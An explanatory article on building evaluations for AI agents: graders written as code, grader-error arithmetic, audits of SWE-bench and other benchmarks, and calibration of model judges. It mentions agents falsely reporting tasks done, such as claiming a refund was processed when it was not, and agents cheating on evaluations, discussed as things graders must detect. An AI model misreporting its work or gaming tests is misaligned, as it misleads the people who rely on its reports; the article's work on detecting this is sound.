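# Designing evaluations for AI agents: graders, run isolation and cost

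## What an agent evaluation consists of

An AI agent is a language model that works through a job in steps, using software tools. It can search a database, edit a file or send an email, then choose its next step based on what comes back. An agent evaluation, or "eval", is a test in which the evaluator gives the agent a task, tools and a controlled environment, lets it act, and scores the result. Companies use these tests to judge whether a new version of a product is better than the last, and to see what a newly released model can do. Government institutes use them to find out whether a model could carry out dangerous work, such as breaking into a computer network.

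The vocabulary of agent evaluation is not fully settled. The terms below follow Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. The guide sketches a test in which a support agent handles a refund for a frustrated customer. With a specific customer and order added, that sketch shows all the parts of an evaluation.

### A refund, from request to score

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer support messages, and a customer writes in about a $60 kettle that arrived broken.

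Evaluators turn this situation into a task, which is one test with defined inputs and success criteria. The inputs are the customer's first message and the starting state of the shop's records, which show a $60 order, an open support ticket and no refund. To succeed, the agent must confirm the customer's identity, refund the order and close the ticket. A real customer would also answer questions and perhaps lose patience, so a second language model often plays the customer. τ-Bench, a public set of retail and airline support tasks, works this way.

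The environment is whatever the agent can read or change during the test. In the refund example, it consists of a copy of the shop's database, the text of the refund policy, and tools for looking up orders, verifying identity, issuing simulated refunds and sending confirmations.

A language model by itself only produces text, so it needs software around it, called an agent harness (or, by some developers, a scaffold), before it can refund anything. The harness sends the model the conversation so far and a description of each tool. The model replies with either a message for the customer or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "refund $60 on order 1182". The harness executes the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. This cycle, called the agent loop, repeats until the agent finishes or reaches a limit.

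In a good run, the agent reads the policy, verifies the customer's identity, pays the refund, closes the ticket, sends a confirmation and writes, "Your refund is processed." This run is one trial, or one attempt at one task. It produces a transcript and an outcome. The transcript is the full record of messages, tool calls, tool results and reasoning. The outcome is the state of the environment when the trial ends.

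The agent's closing sentence is model-generated text in the transcript, and it may be false. The refund tool may have returned an error that the agent ignored, the agent may have refunded a different order by the same customer, or it may have read the policy and reassured the customer without calling the tool. In each case, the closing sentence is the same and the kettle has not been refunded. Someone who read the whole transcript would probably catch these failures, but even a careful reader would miss a tool that reported success while the payment system recorded nothing. Detecting that requires a database query, which is why Anthropic defines the outcome of a flight-booking task as a reservation in the database, whatever the agent has told the traveller. An agent may also tell the customer it could not help when the database shows a refund.

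Products differ in what they accept as evidence of success. *Agent and model evaluations in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform are now GA*, Google's July 2026 announcement of its current evaluation service, describes a ready-made "Task Success" grader that works from "observable outcomes and confirmations in the agent's responses". A confirmation in a response is weaker evidence than a database record, so a team that uses such a grader for refunds would still want to check the records.

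A grader is the logic that scores a trial. It can be a piece of code, a language model that applies a rubric (a written list of criteria), or a person. Anthropic's refund sketch has four graders:

- a check of the final state, which looks for a resolved ticket and a processed refund;
- a check of tool calls, which requires that the agent verified identity, refunded no more than $100 and sent a confirmation;
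- a limit of ten turns;
- a model grader, which decides whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and kept to the policy it had looked up.

The sketch also records token counts (tokens are the word fragments models read and write) and response times, without a pass mark for either. Anthropic included this many graders for illustration and expects most real tasks to need fewer.

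The evaluator must then combine the graders' verdicts into one score. Under a binary rule, every grader must pass. Under a weighted rule, the combined score must reach a threshold, and the choice of weights matters a good deal. If the state check is worth 60 points, the tool calls 20 and the rubric 20, with a pass mark of 80, a curt agent that follows procedure and pays the refund passes, but so does a polite agent that pays it without checking the customer's identity. Few shops would accept the second result. A hybrid rule avoids it by making the identity check compulsory and weighting the rest.

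The evaluation harness is the software that sets up the database, launches the trials, records them, applies the graders and adds up the results. It is easy to confuse with the agent harness, which is part of the system being tested.

Other developers use different terms. Google Cloud's *Agent evaluation* calls a task an "eval case", its execution "inference", the transcript a "trace" and the scores "metrics". OpenAI also usually uses "trace", and its *Trace grading* documentation covers scoring the full log rather than only the final result.

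### How agents differ from single answers

Evaluators mostly tested earlier language models by asking a question and having a grader compare the model's answer with the expected one. This method still works for a question like "What is your returns policy?", but not for the kettle example.

One reason is the number of steps. If an agent has a 97% chance of getting each step right and cannot repair mistakes, it completes ten steps without error about 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰) and fifty steps about 22% of the time. Agents do repair some mistakes, so these figures are too pessimistic as a forecast, but they show how small error rates compound over a long task. The steps also introduce new places for errors to occur. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* describes a shop's support system at several stages of complexity. When the model only sorts messages into categories, the evaluator checks whether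 it followed instructions and chose the right label. When the model is an agent, the evaluator must also check whether it picked the right tool and gave it the right order number. If several specialised agents share the work, each handoff between them also needs a test.

Agents also change the things they work on. After a successful trial, the shop's database contains a refund, and a second trial on the same database would start with the problem already solved. The evaluator has to restore the starting state before repeating the test.

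There is usually more than one good way to do a task. For example, the agent might look up an order before or after it verifies the customer. Sometimes the agent takes an approach that the people who wrote the test didn't expect. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 handled a flight-booking problem in τ²-Bench, the successor to τ-Bench, by finding a loophole in the airline's policy. The benchmark marked this as a failure. Anthropic considers it a better solution for the user, though an airline might disagree.

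Finally, the score reflects both the model and the agent harness. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that a model may finish a long task in a harness that tracks progress and retries failed actions, yet never complete it in a simpler one. The token budget also affects the score. OpenAI cites a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still climbing at the top of the range. "Model A scores 60%" is therefore incomplete without the harness, tools and budget, which OpenAI asks evaluators to report and to match to the claim they are making. It recommends the strongest credible setup for finding out what a system can do, and fixed tasks, scoring and budget with a shared set of harnesses for comparing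 systems.

### Capability and regression evaluations

How a team should interpret a score depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A capability evaluation measures what an agent can do, and it should start with a low pass rate, because a team learns little from tasks its agent already handles. A regression evaluation checks that the agent can still do what it did before, so its pass rate should stay close to 100%.

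For the shop, a refund split between a gift card and a credit card might belong in the capability suite. If the agent handles it correctly one time in five, it has room to improve. The plain $60 refund, which the agent has handled for months, belongs in the regression suite, where a drop to 80% would mean that a recent change had broken something. Anthropic suggests moving tasks from the capability suite to the regression suite once the agent passes them reliably. Once the agent passes every task in a suite, the suite can still reveal a decline but not an improvement.

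In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026) focus mostly on preventing decline. They describe developers who run a large public benchmark, see the total move by a few points and have no idea why. Alongside such benchmarks, Mullen and Gunderman recommend "behavioral" evaluations, which test one observable action at a time. Their example asks an agent about the weather in Mountain View and checks that it searched the web before answering.

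### Who gives the advice, and on what basis

Most of the published advice on building agent evaluations comes from companies that sell models or agent software, and rests mainly on their own experience. Anthropic's guide is the fullest. Mikaela Grace, Jeremy Hadfield, Rodrigo Olivares and Jiri De Jonghe based it on internal work and work with customers, and they call the advice "field-tested". They support it with product histories and individual incidents, but report no experiment comparing teams that followed a recommendation with teams that did not.

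OpenAI has published several pieces for different readers. *Testing Agent Skills Systematically with Evals* (Kundel and Chua, 2026) gives developers one worked example, a test of a "skill" (a packaged set of instructions) for the company's coding agent Codex. The May 2026 playbook offers outside evaluators "lessons we've learned so far". *Evaluation best practices* is undated general documentation, now filed under "Legacy APIs". It accompanied OpenAI's hosted Evals platform, which is scheduled to shut down on 30 November 2026, according to the company's *Deprecations* page. The page directs users to another tool, Promptfoo.

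Mullen and Gunderman of Google write from experience with coding agents. *Why evaluate agents*, the manual for the evaluation features of Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), cites no studies for its recommendations.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers less ground but shows more of its data. It draws on 6,390 transcripts from agents built on nine models, which attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks (an average of ten attempts per model and task). In the United States, CAISI, the AI centre of the standards agency NIST, has published a write-up on how models can cheat on agent evaluations and contributed practices to a joint research paper with the UK institute and other evaluators. NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government AI institutes, considers that much of its best practice document also applies to agents. It refers readers to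 more detailed work, including NIST's AI 800-2, for agent reliability, harness design and the configuration of test environments.

The guides draw on each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent. The software company Red Hat, for instance, advises starting every trial from a clean state and cites Anthropic's guide as the reason.

### The main recommendations

Anthropic's guide contains all nine of the following recommendations. The other developers repeat many of them and depart from a few.

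1. Start with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures. Anthropic reasons that early changes to an agent tend to have large effects, which a small set can detect. Kundel and Chua suggest 10 to 20 prompts for a single skill. There is some disagreement about timing: Anthropic wants evaluations from the beginning, whereas Mullen and Gunderman see no sense in them until a coding agent is good enough for its developers to use on its own code.

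2. Write a reference solution for each task, a known answer that passes every grader. This proves that the task is solvable and that the graders work. The task description should also mention everything that the graders check, so that two experts would reach the same verdict independently.

3. Prefer graders written as code, turn to model graders where the task needs more flexibility, and use people sparingly. Kundel and Chua follow the same order, with code first and a rubric second. ADK's manual begins from the opposite concern, that strict pass-or-fail checks often suit agents badly because their behaviour varies.

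4. Grade what the agent produced and leave the route to the agent. Here the guidance conflicts. ADK's default settings demand a 100% match with an expected list of tool calls. Mullen and Gunderman would check for specific actions in simple tasks and judge complex ones by their results. Anthropic's own refund sketch requires three tool calls, though in no particular order, and one of them, the identity check, is something the shop needs even when the refund comes out right.

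5. Give partial credit. A support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to pay the refund has done better than one that fails at once, and Anthropic wants the score to reflect this.

6. Calibrate model graders against human experts. Anthropic adds that a model grader should have the option of answering "Unknown", and that a separate grader should judge each quality. OpenAI also recommends calibration, and prefers pass-or-fail verdicts or comparisons between two answers because it considers them more reliable.

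7. Start every trial from a clean environment, with no files or cached data left over from earlier ones.

8. Run several trials of each task, since an agent may pass once and fail the next time. The team must then decide whether one success in several attempts is enough or whether every attempt has to succeed. Mullen and Gunderman likewise advise against blocking a code change because of a single run, and track pass rates over batches.

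9. Read the transcripts. Anthropic does not take a score at face value until someone has looked into the evaluation and read some of them. OpenAI asks evaluators to review samples every time they run an assessment, and the AI Security Institute encourages others to make the review systematic and quantitative.

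## Graders written as code

A grader written as code is a program that inspects what a trial left behind and returns a verdict. Anthropic prefers such graders because they are fast, cheap and reproducible, but warns that they can wrongly fail an agent that does the job in a way the programmer did not foresee. Because these graders are reproducible, one that rejects a correct answer will reject it in every trial, so running more trials does not average the mistake away.

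### What each kind reads and where it goes wrong

The simplest code graders use text matching, which compares the agent's final answer with a stored one. They may require identical text, search for the stored text anywhere in the answer, or allow a numerical tolerance. Strict matching can fail correct answers. In CORE-Bench, a set of tasks in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, the grader rejected "96.12" because the stored answer was "96.124991…". *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) attributes such failures to instructions that don't specify how many digits to give.

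Loose matching produces false passes. A check for the string "refundable" also accepts "not refundable", and an agent can pass by listing every candidate answer, since the right one will be among them. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that loose matching and an unvalidated model grader together inflated scores by 1.4–5.2% on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites.

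Coding benchmarks mostly rely on unit tests, which are small programs that run a piece of the agent's code and check the result. SWE-bench, the best-known example, gives an agent a real software project and a bug report, and the agent has to write a code change (a "patch") in response. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes the two sets of tests, hidden from the agent, that grade the patch. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and must pass on the patched code, which indicates that the bug is gone. The pass-to-pass tests pass before the change and must still pass after it, which indicates that the patch has not broken anything else. A patch succeeds only if it passes both sets.

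SWE-bench takes its tests from the project developers' own fix for each bug, so a test may check details specific to that fix. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an example from the web framework Django. The bug report describes a date field that crashes when someone enters an enormous year. The hidden test requires the field to return exactly the string "0-0-0", which the report never mentions. A patch that returned the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, would fix the crash but fail the test.

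Unit tests can let incorrect code pass when they check only part of the task. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asked for a cache but tested only its error handling, so a cache that never stored anything passed. Testing a program on many random inputs helps only if the inputs vary in ways that could expose errors. KernelBench, a benchmark of code for graphics processors, varied the numbers in its test data but not the data's shape or memory layout. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

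A state check reads the environment after the trial and compares it with the expected result. For the broken kettle, it would query the shop's database for a processed refund and a resolved ticket. If it reads only those two fields, it will also pass an agent that refunds the kettle but mistakenly cancels the customer's next order, so Zhu and colleagues advise also checking what should have stayed the same. A state check may also rely on evidence that is too weak. CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, looked for a certain command in the database log, but the log entry did not prove that the database had executed the command. This flaw raised scores by 32.5%.

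A grader produces false fails when a task has several correct end states but the grader accepts only one, or when its check depends on something that changes. OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary desktop software, located parts of live web pages by their position in the page's code. Zhu and colleagues found that website redesigns had broken 13 of its 46 browser tasks, which lowered one leading agent's score on those 46 by 28 points.

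Static analysis examines code without running it. In Anthropic's sketch of a coding task to repair a login flaw, three standard tools check the agent's code for style errors, type errors and known security mistakes. Each tool returns a list of warnings, which the evaluator has to turn into a pass mark. A refund function can satisfy all three tools and still refund the wrong order, while a correct function may draw a warning about its formatting. Static analysis is therefore more useful as a supplement to tests. Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering*, a leaderboard for code quality, lists GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra at almost the same solve rate by one measure (32.1% and 31.6% at their highest effort setting), but their verbosity scores are 0.376 and 0.158, a difference the tests did not detect.

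A tool-call check searches the transcript for calls with given names and arguments, sometimes in a given order, and returns either a verdict or the share of expected calls it found. It wrongly fails an agent that reaches the right result with other calls, for example one that took the order number from the customer's message instead of looking it up. It wrongly passes an agent that made the expected call but ignored an error, for example from the payment tool. Anthropic's refund sketch sets no order for the calls, so it also passes an agent that pays the refund before checking the customer's identity.

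### The arithmetic of grader error

Suppose an agent truly succeeds in a share *p* of its trials. The grader passes a share *s* of the correct trials and rejects a share *t* of the wrong ones. The score that the evaluator sees is then

observed score = *s*·*p* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *p*)

where the first term counts correct trials that the grader passed and the other counts wrong trials that slipped through. A grader with *s* = 0.95 and *t* = 0.90 sounds respectable, and it gives these scores:

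| True success rate | Observed score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 20% | 27% |
| 60% | 61% |
| 70% | 69.5% |
| 90% | 86.5% |
| 100% | 95% |

The scores near the middle look accurate because the grader's two kinds of error happen to nearly cancel there. At a true pass rate of 60%, the grader wrongly fails 3 trials in every 100 and wrongly passes 4. With these error rates, the errors cancel exactly at a true pass rate of two-thirds. The grader's scores are too high below that rate and too low above it.

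Grader errors shrink the measured difference between two agents, whatever their true pass rates. Rewriting the formula as (1 − *t*) + (*s* + *t* − 1)·*p* shows that the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by *s* + *t* − 1, here 0.85. A ten-point improvement appears as 8.5 points. With a poor grader (*s* = 0.75, *t* = 0.75), it appears as five, and a team comparing two versions of an agent could easily mistake it for noise.

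This assumes that the grader makes the same errors for every agent, which is often untrue. Suppose agent A succeeds 70% of the time and agent B 65%, but A tends to find unusual solutions. The grader passes only 80% of A's successes (*s* = 0.80) and 95% of B's (*s* = 0.95). If it also correctly fails 90% of each agent's failures (*t* = 0.90), A scores 59% and B about 65%. The better agent gets the lower score, and no correction that uses the same *s* and *t* for both agents can fix this.

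Evaluators seldom know either number. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, points out that a benchmark with one deterministic grader has no other rater to compare it with, so its reliability goes unmeasured. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve, the company behind a rival benchmark, tried to measure grader error. Datacurve ran ten model configurations three times each on 30 random tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, and had a language model judge the patches. According to VentureBeat, the benchmark's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. If these are the error rates in the formula (*s* = 0.76, *t* = 0.915), a ten-point gap shrinks to under seven. They may instead be shares of all trials, in which case the average score was 15.5 points too low. The judge's own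 mistakes also affect both figures.

### What audits of public benchmarks found

The best evidence on code graders comes from public benchmarks, because outsiders can inspect their tasks and tests. In July 2025 Zhu and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which separates faults in task validity from faults in outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that the grader passes a trial if and only if the agent has done the task. The formula above covers only outcome validity. If a task depends on a website that no longer exists, the grader may be correct to fail every agent, but the score doesn't measure their ability.

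Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular open benchmarks and ran experiments to measure the faults they found. Seven of the ten had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. They deliberately chose well-known benchmarks, so these counts are not an estimate for benchmarks in general, though obscure ones have presumably had less scrutiny. Using the checklist to repair CVE-Bench also removed 33 points of overestimation.

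Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, shows that faults can survive a careful release. People and language models reviewed the tasks and tried to exploit the graders beforehand, yet within months the benchmark's issue trackers held more than 50 open defect reports. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) then audited the whole set. One AI agent gathered task files, old transcripts and user reports, a second labelled the defect and drafted a repair, and a third ran the reference solution and challenged the label. The maintainers decided what to accept.

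They repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. In 57% of these, the grader did not match the instruction. For example, a query-optimisation task required the agent to leave the database file identical byte for byte, but this requirement was missing from the instruction. In 43%, a software package, website or other outside resource had changed since the release. Tight limits on memory, disk space or time affected 29% (some tasks had more than one defect).

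Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on the old and repaired versions of the benchmark. Scores changed by up to 12 points, mostly upwards, but the order of the agents barely changed. The rank correlation was 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order, and no agent moved more than three places. Five tasks with repaired graders accounted for about 63% of the total change in pass rates on the modified tasks. Agents passed each of these five at most 15% of the time before the repair and more than half the time afterwards. The two weakest agents scored lower on the repaired version, because most of the repaired tasks were too hard for them anyway and some repairs removed undeserved passes.

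A team using the faulty version would have chosen correctly between two agents at opposite ends of that table, but might not have between neighbours. The faulty version also gave the wrong figure for the share of such work an agent can do. Faulty graders waste money too. In an earlier abstract of the audit, Buchanan, Linderman and Re calculated that 28.8% of the tokens charged to failed trials on the changed tasks had gone into work that the repaired version verifies as solvable.

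### CORE-Bench and the METR thresholds

In a more dramatic case from Anthropic's guide, Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95% after a researcher found faults in the grading and ran the model in a less restrictive harness. The benchmark's maintainers separated the two causes in their post *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Replacing their standard harness with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, raised the score from 42% to 78% with the original graders. Correcting the grades on eight tasks and dropping a ninth, which needed a dataset from a dead link, raised it to 95%. About two-thirds of the gain came from the harness, so the case is weaker evidence against strict grading than it first appears.

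Seventeen points is still a large grading error, and part of it came from how the grader allowed for rounding and noise. The maintainers had run each task three times by hand and built a 95% prediction interval from the results. When all three runs gave the same number, the interval had no width, and the grader rejected answers that differed only in the last decimal places. Nobody noticed this while the best agents scored around 20%. Opus 4.5 also solved some tasks by correct methods the maintainers had not expected. They regraded its answers by hand, which makes its 95% score hard to compare with other models' scores from the automatic grader.

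Anthropic also describes tasks from METR, an organisation that measures the length of the jobs AI agents can complete. Some of these tasks told the agent to reach a certain score, but the grader required it to exceed that score. An agent that followed the instructions and stopped at the target therefore failed, while one that ignored the target and kept optimising passed. As in the case from the arithmetic where the grader's errors depend on the agent, these errors affected some agents more than others, and they penalised the ones that followed instructions. Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks or the effect on any model's score.

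### SWE-bench Verified and its successors

The SWE-bench family's graders have received more scrutiny than any other code graders. SWE-bench Verified came from a 2024 audit in which OpenAI had 93 developers review 1,699 tasks and kept 500. *RoboBugBench* (2026) notes that the review measured only whether tests wrongly reject valid patches, not whether they accept bad ones. On its *SWE-bench Verified* page, the research group Epoch AI put the remaining error rate at 5–10%.

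Later audits found more flawed tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. In one, the hidden tests imported a function called "get_annotation". The bug report never mentions that name, so the tests crashed on any patch that used a different one. Another task came from a change that fixed three bugs, and its tests checked all three fixes even though its description mentioned only one of the bugs.

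OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, partly for this reason and partly because models had seen the solutions in training, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. In July, after auditing SWE-Bench Pro too, it withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Dan and colleagues have since reviewed all 731 public SWE-Bench Pro tasks and released a repaired version. Aggarwal and Hu examined both Verified and Pro, but only for tests that require details not stated in the task.

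| Audit | Tasks covered | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 often-failed tasks in Verified | At least six engineers per task | 59.4% flawed |
| Aggarwal and Hu, November 2026 | All 500 in Verified | Two language models | 23% too strict |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | 731 in Pro, with close review of 286 | AI agents and a researcher; separately, five engineers per task | 27.4% and 34.1% broken |
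| Aggarwal and Hu, November 2026 | 731 in Pro | Two language models | 35% too strict |
| Dan and colleagues, October 2026 | 731 in Pro | AI agents, then 23 engineers | 66% repaired or removed |

The percentages differ largely because the audits counted different things. OpenAI's 59.4% applies only to tasks it selected because a model kept failing them. That is 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the full 500, which is still well above Epoch AI's estimate. The 66% is high because it includes 223 tasks in which Dan and colleagues changed only the grading files, often just to run the relevant tests instead of the whole project's, and 15 whose instructions they reworded without fixing any defect. A repaired task had not necessarily given wrong verdicts. At the low end, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports one person's audit of the whole set, in which 15–24% of the tasks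 were judged unsolvable.

Aggarwal and Hu first checked their two judges against tasks whose status was already known. The judges caught 89% of the overly strict tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. Aggarwal and Hu then had a language model loosen the flagged tests in Verified, and ran the loosened tests on 2,186 patches that the 30 leading agents had submitted and that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests. This time 61% passed. Loosening any test lets more patches through, so they also forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of patches passed those. The difference suggests that many of the rejected patches were correct. The 61% is an upper limit on the share that were correct, because a patch may be wrong in the part that the looser test no longer checks.

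The same data support a rule of thumb in Anthropic's guide that a task no frontier model ever passes is more often broken than hard. The judges flagged 85% of the Verified tasks that none of the 30 leading agents had solved, compared with 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of the agents had solved. As agents improve, flawed tasks make up a growing share of their failures. The best system Dan and colleagues tested solved 99.4% of the tasks in the repaired SWE-Bench Pro.

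False passes have received less attention but may matter as much. Aggarwal and Hu cite SWE-ABS, a 2026 project that wrote stronger tests for Verified. Those tests rejected about 20% of the patches from the 30 leading agents that the original tests had accepted, and all 30 agents changed rank. A benchmark can therefore be too strict on some tasks and too lenient on others, and these errors may go unnoticed when the total score is accurate.

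Repairing one kind of error can cause the other. Loosening a test raises *s* and may lower *t*. For example, one of the tests that Aggarwal and Hu's model relaxed would accept any absolute file path that names the program "pylint", including a wrong one. Dan and colleagues repaired the instructions instead of loosening the tests. They added a sentence when a test checked reasonable behaviour that the instruction had left out, and discarded the task when a test checked an incidental detail of the original fix, since describing that detail would have given the solution away. An engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution then tried to solve the edited version from its text, and the edit went into the release only if that solution passed the hidden tests. The review took the engineers 404 hours, but a team with 30 tasks of its own could do the same in a few days.

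### Grading results or grading steps

Anthropic advises grading the result and letting the agent choose how to reach it. It bases this advice on its own experience and gives no figures. The audits are consistent with the advice, since many of the false fails they found come from tests that check how a programmer solved the problem rather than whether it is fixed.

The flight booking that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" in τ²-Bench is a less straightforward example. The model found a loophole that served the customer well, but a grader that checked only the result could still have failed it. A program that compares the final database with one expected state will reject a booking the designers didn't foresee, whatever steps the model took. The designers' mistake was in their list of acceptable results. To get the list right, they would have had to foresee the loophole and decide whether the airline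 would accept it, which is a policy question they would face whether they graded results or steps.

When a requirement concerns safety, privacy or permission, the evaluator has to check the agent's steps, because the result may not show whether the agent met it. A refund paid after an identity check can leave the same database row as a refund paid without one. An agent that opens another customer's file and closes it again changes nothing, and a coding agent that copies a published fix from the internet may still submit a correct patch.

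Such checks are less brittle when they enforce a rule without prescribing the agent's other steps. The rule "No refund before a successful identity check" allows any number of valid approaches, and it catches an agent that issues the refund first, which Anthropic's sketch would miss. The program should read the tool's reply as well as the call, because the call alone doesn't show that the identity check succeeded.

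Steps that merely tend to accompany success are better left out of the pass condition. Dan and colleagues found that coding agents that ran tests after their last edit had roughly twice the odds of solving the task, across three models. This finding is useful for improving an agent, but a grader that required the step would fail every correct patch from an agent that skipped it. Anthropic's sketch of a coding task includes this kind of requirement.

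### Partial credit

Anthropic also recommends partial credit, which is a plausible way to describe how far an agent got. However, Anthropic reports no comparison to show whether partial credit leads a team to better decisions.

Partial credit can lead to choosing a worse agent. Suppose a refund task has three equally weighted parts, the last of which is paying the customer. Agent A completes all three parts in half of its trials and none in the others, so it scores 50%. Agent B always completes the first two parts but never pays, so it scores 67% without refunding any customers.

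On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, the ranking of agents depends on the scoring rule. The leaderboard reports "strict", "isolated" and "core" solve rates, from most to least demanding. Among its three highest-placed entries, GPT-6 Astra has the highest strict rate (16.3%), GPT-5.6 Sol the highest isolated rate (32.1%), and Claude Opus 5.5 the highest core rate (74.0%). These figures do not show which ranking best predicts how useful the agents are. Testing that would require choosing agents under each rule and comparing how they perform in real use.

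All-or-nothing scoring becomes more likely to reject correct work as the number of checks grows. If a task has ten checks, and each wrongly rejects 1% of correct work independently of the others, the task rejects nearly 10% of correct trials. Partial scores are most useful when every version of an agent scores zero under all-or-nothing scoring, because they show which version gets further. For the refund agent, a sensible arrangement is to store the result of each check separately, use those results to find where trials fail, and base release decisions on the share of trials in which the agent properly identified the customer and the customer got the money.

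## Graders that are language models

Code can confirm that the shop refunded $60 to the right customer, but it cannot easily decide whether the agent's message was kind or explained the refund clearly. Anthropic's refund sketch uses a model grader, often called a "judge", for those questions. A judge can grade answers that no programmer listed in advance, but it also passes some bad work and fails some good work. Its scores mean little until the evaluator has measured how often it makes these mistakes.

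### What a judge reads and returns

The evaluation harness sends the judge a prompt that contains the agent's work and instructions for grading it. The work may be only the last message or the whole transcript, including tool calls and their results. The prompt may also include a reference answer and a rubric. The judge replies with a verdict in a format the harness can read, usually with a short reason.

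The material a judge is given limits which faults it can find. If it reads only "Your refund is processed", it can assess the tone but can't tell whether the agent called the refund tool. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking whether agents follow procedures, used two kinds of judge. One read the question, the answer and the tool record, and decided whether the record supported every factual claim. The other read only the question and the answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. An answer can be correct by luck even when the record doesn't support it, so a team has to decide whether it wants to measure correctness or support.

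Judges come in several forms:

- A single score, such as 1 to 5 for the whole conversation.
- Rubric items, each with its own verdict.
- Pairwise comparison, in which the judge reads two answers and picks the better one. This ranks agents but gives no pass rate, since both answers may be bad.
- Several judges voting, usually by majority.
- A judge with tools, which can open files or query a database and is therefore an agent itself.

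Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, used a judge with tools to look for cheating in a benchmark of AI research skill. The judge could read the task, all the transcripts and the logs, and had up to 100 turns per run. Jaffe and Sherburn then checked every flagged submission by hand. These checks catch false positives, but would not reveal cheating that the judge missed.

### One transcript, two rubrics

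Suppose the customer with the broken kettle gives her order number in her first message. The agent apologises for the kettle, asks for the order number, verifies her identity, retrieves the refund policy and pays the $60. It ends with "All done! Your refund is processed and you'll have the money today," although the policy it retrieved gives three to five working days.

A vague rubric might read, "Was the agent empathetic and helpful? Score from 1 to 5." A score of 4 could be justified because the agent was polite and paid quickly, but so could a 2, because it asked for something the customer had already provided and promised the wrong date. The rubric doesn't specify which matters more. With a pass mark of 3, the same conversation passes or fails depending on how the judge interprets "helpful".

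A specific rubric turns the question into four smaller ones:

| Criterion | Evidence in the transcript | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges that the kettle arrived broken | Apologises for it in the first reply | Pass |
| Does not ask for information already given | Asks for the order number again | Fail |
| States the amount and where the money will go | Gives neither | Fail |
| Statements about timing match the retrieved policy | "Today", against three to five working days | Fail |

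Two judges are more likely to agree on verdicts that follow a rubric, and these verdicts show a developer what to fix. But a rubric covers only what its writer thought of. For example, an agent that opens with a stock apology satisfies an empathy criterion even if it is brusque afterwards.

Missing criteria weakened the rubric used by a company that runs an ordering agent for a Singapore coffee brand. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared the agent's built-in judge with a full human review of the agent's test conversations. The judge scored each conversation on intent, brand voice and personalisation. Of the 30 recurring faults that reviewers confirmed, 15 had no criterion of their own. These included losing track of the cart's contents, mishandling the customer's confirmation of an order and ignoring an allergy.

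The judge could write a free-text note about a suspected bug, and did so in 125 of 220 conversations. According to a keyword search, 114 of those notes described a problem with the cart or the confirmation step, and in 113 of those cases the judge marked the conversation down for "brand voice". The low marks had no effect because the company's release gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded rule. All 220 conversations passed. In one batch of 100 conversations, reviewers confirmed 23 defects, none of which the gate flagged.

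Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model mostly detected the faults but the system around it discarded the information. This is plausible, but they did not check the notes individually against human verdicts, so some may have been false alarms. Their test conversations also over-represented the long, complicated orders that the gate handled worst.

### Calibrating a judge against people

Calibration means comparing a judge's verdicts with those of experts. The evaluator draws a sample of trials, ideally from the same tasks and agents that the judge will grade later. One or more experts should grade the sample with the same rubric, without seeing the judge's verdicts. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of AI product recommendations, the labelling form displayed the judge's answer. A follow-up check of whether this influenced the labels was so small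 that it had only a 35% chance of detecting a ten-point effect.

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of trials on which the judge and the expert gave the same verdict. It can be badly misleading. Suppose the experts pass 90 of 100 trials and the judge passes all 100. They agree on 90% of trials, but the judge missed all 10 failures and did no better than a program that always prints "pass".

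Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, P_o, with the agreement expected by chance, P_e, given how often each side says "pass":

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

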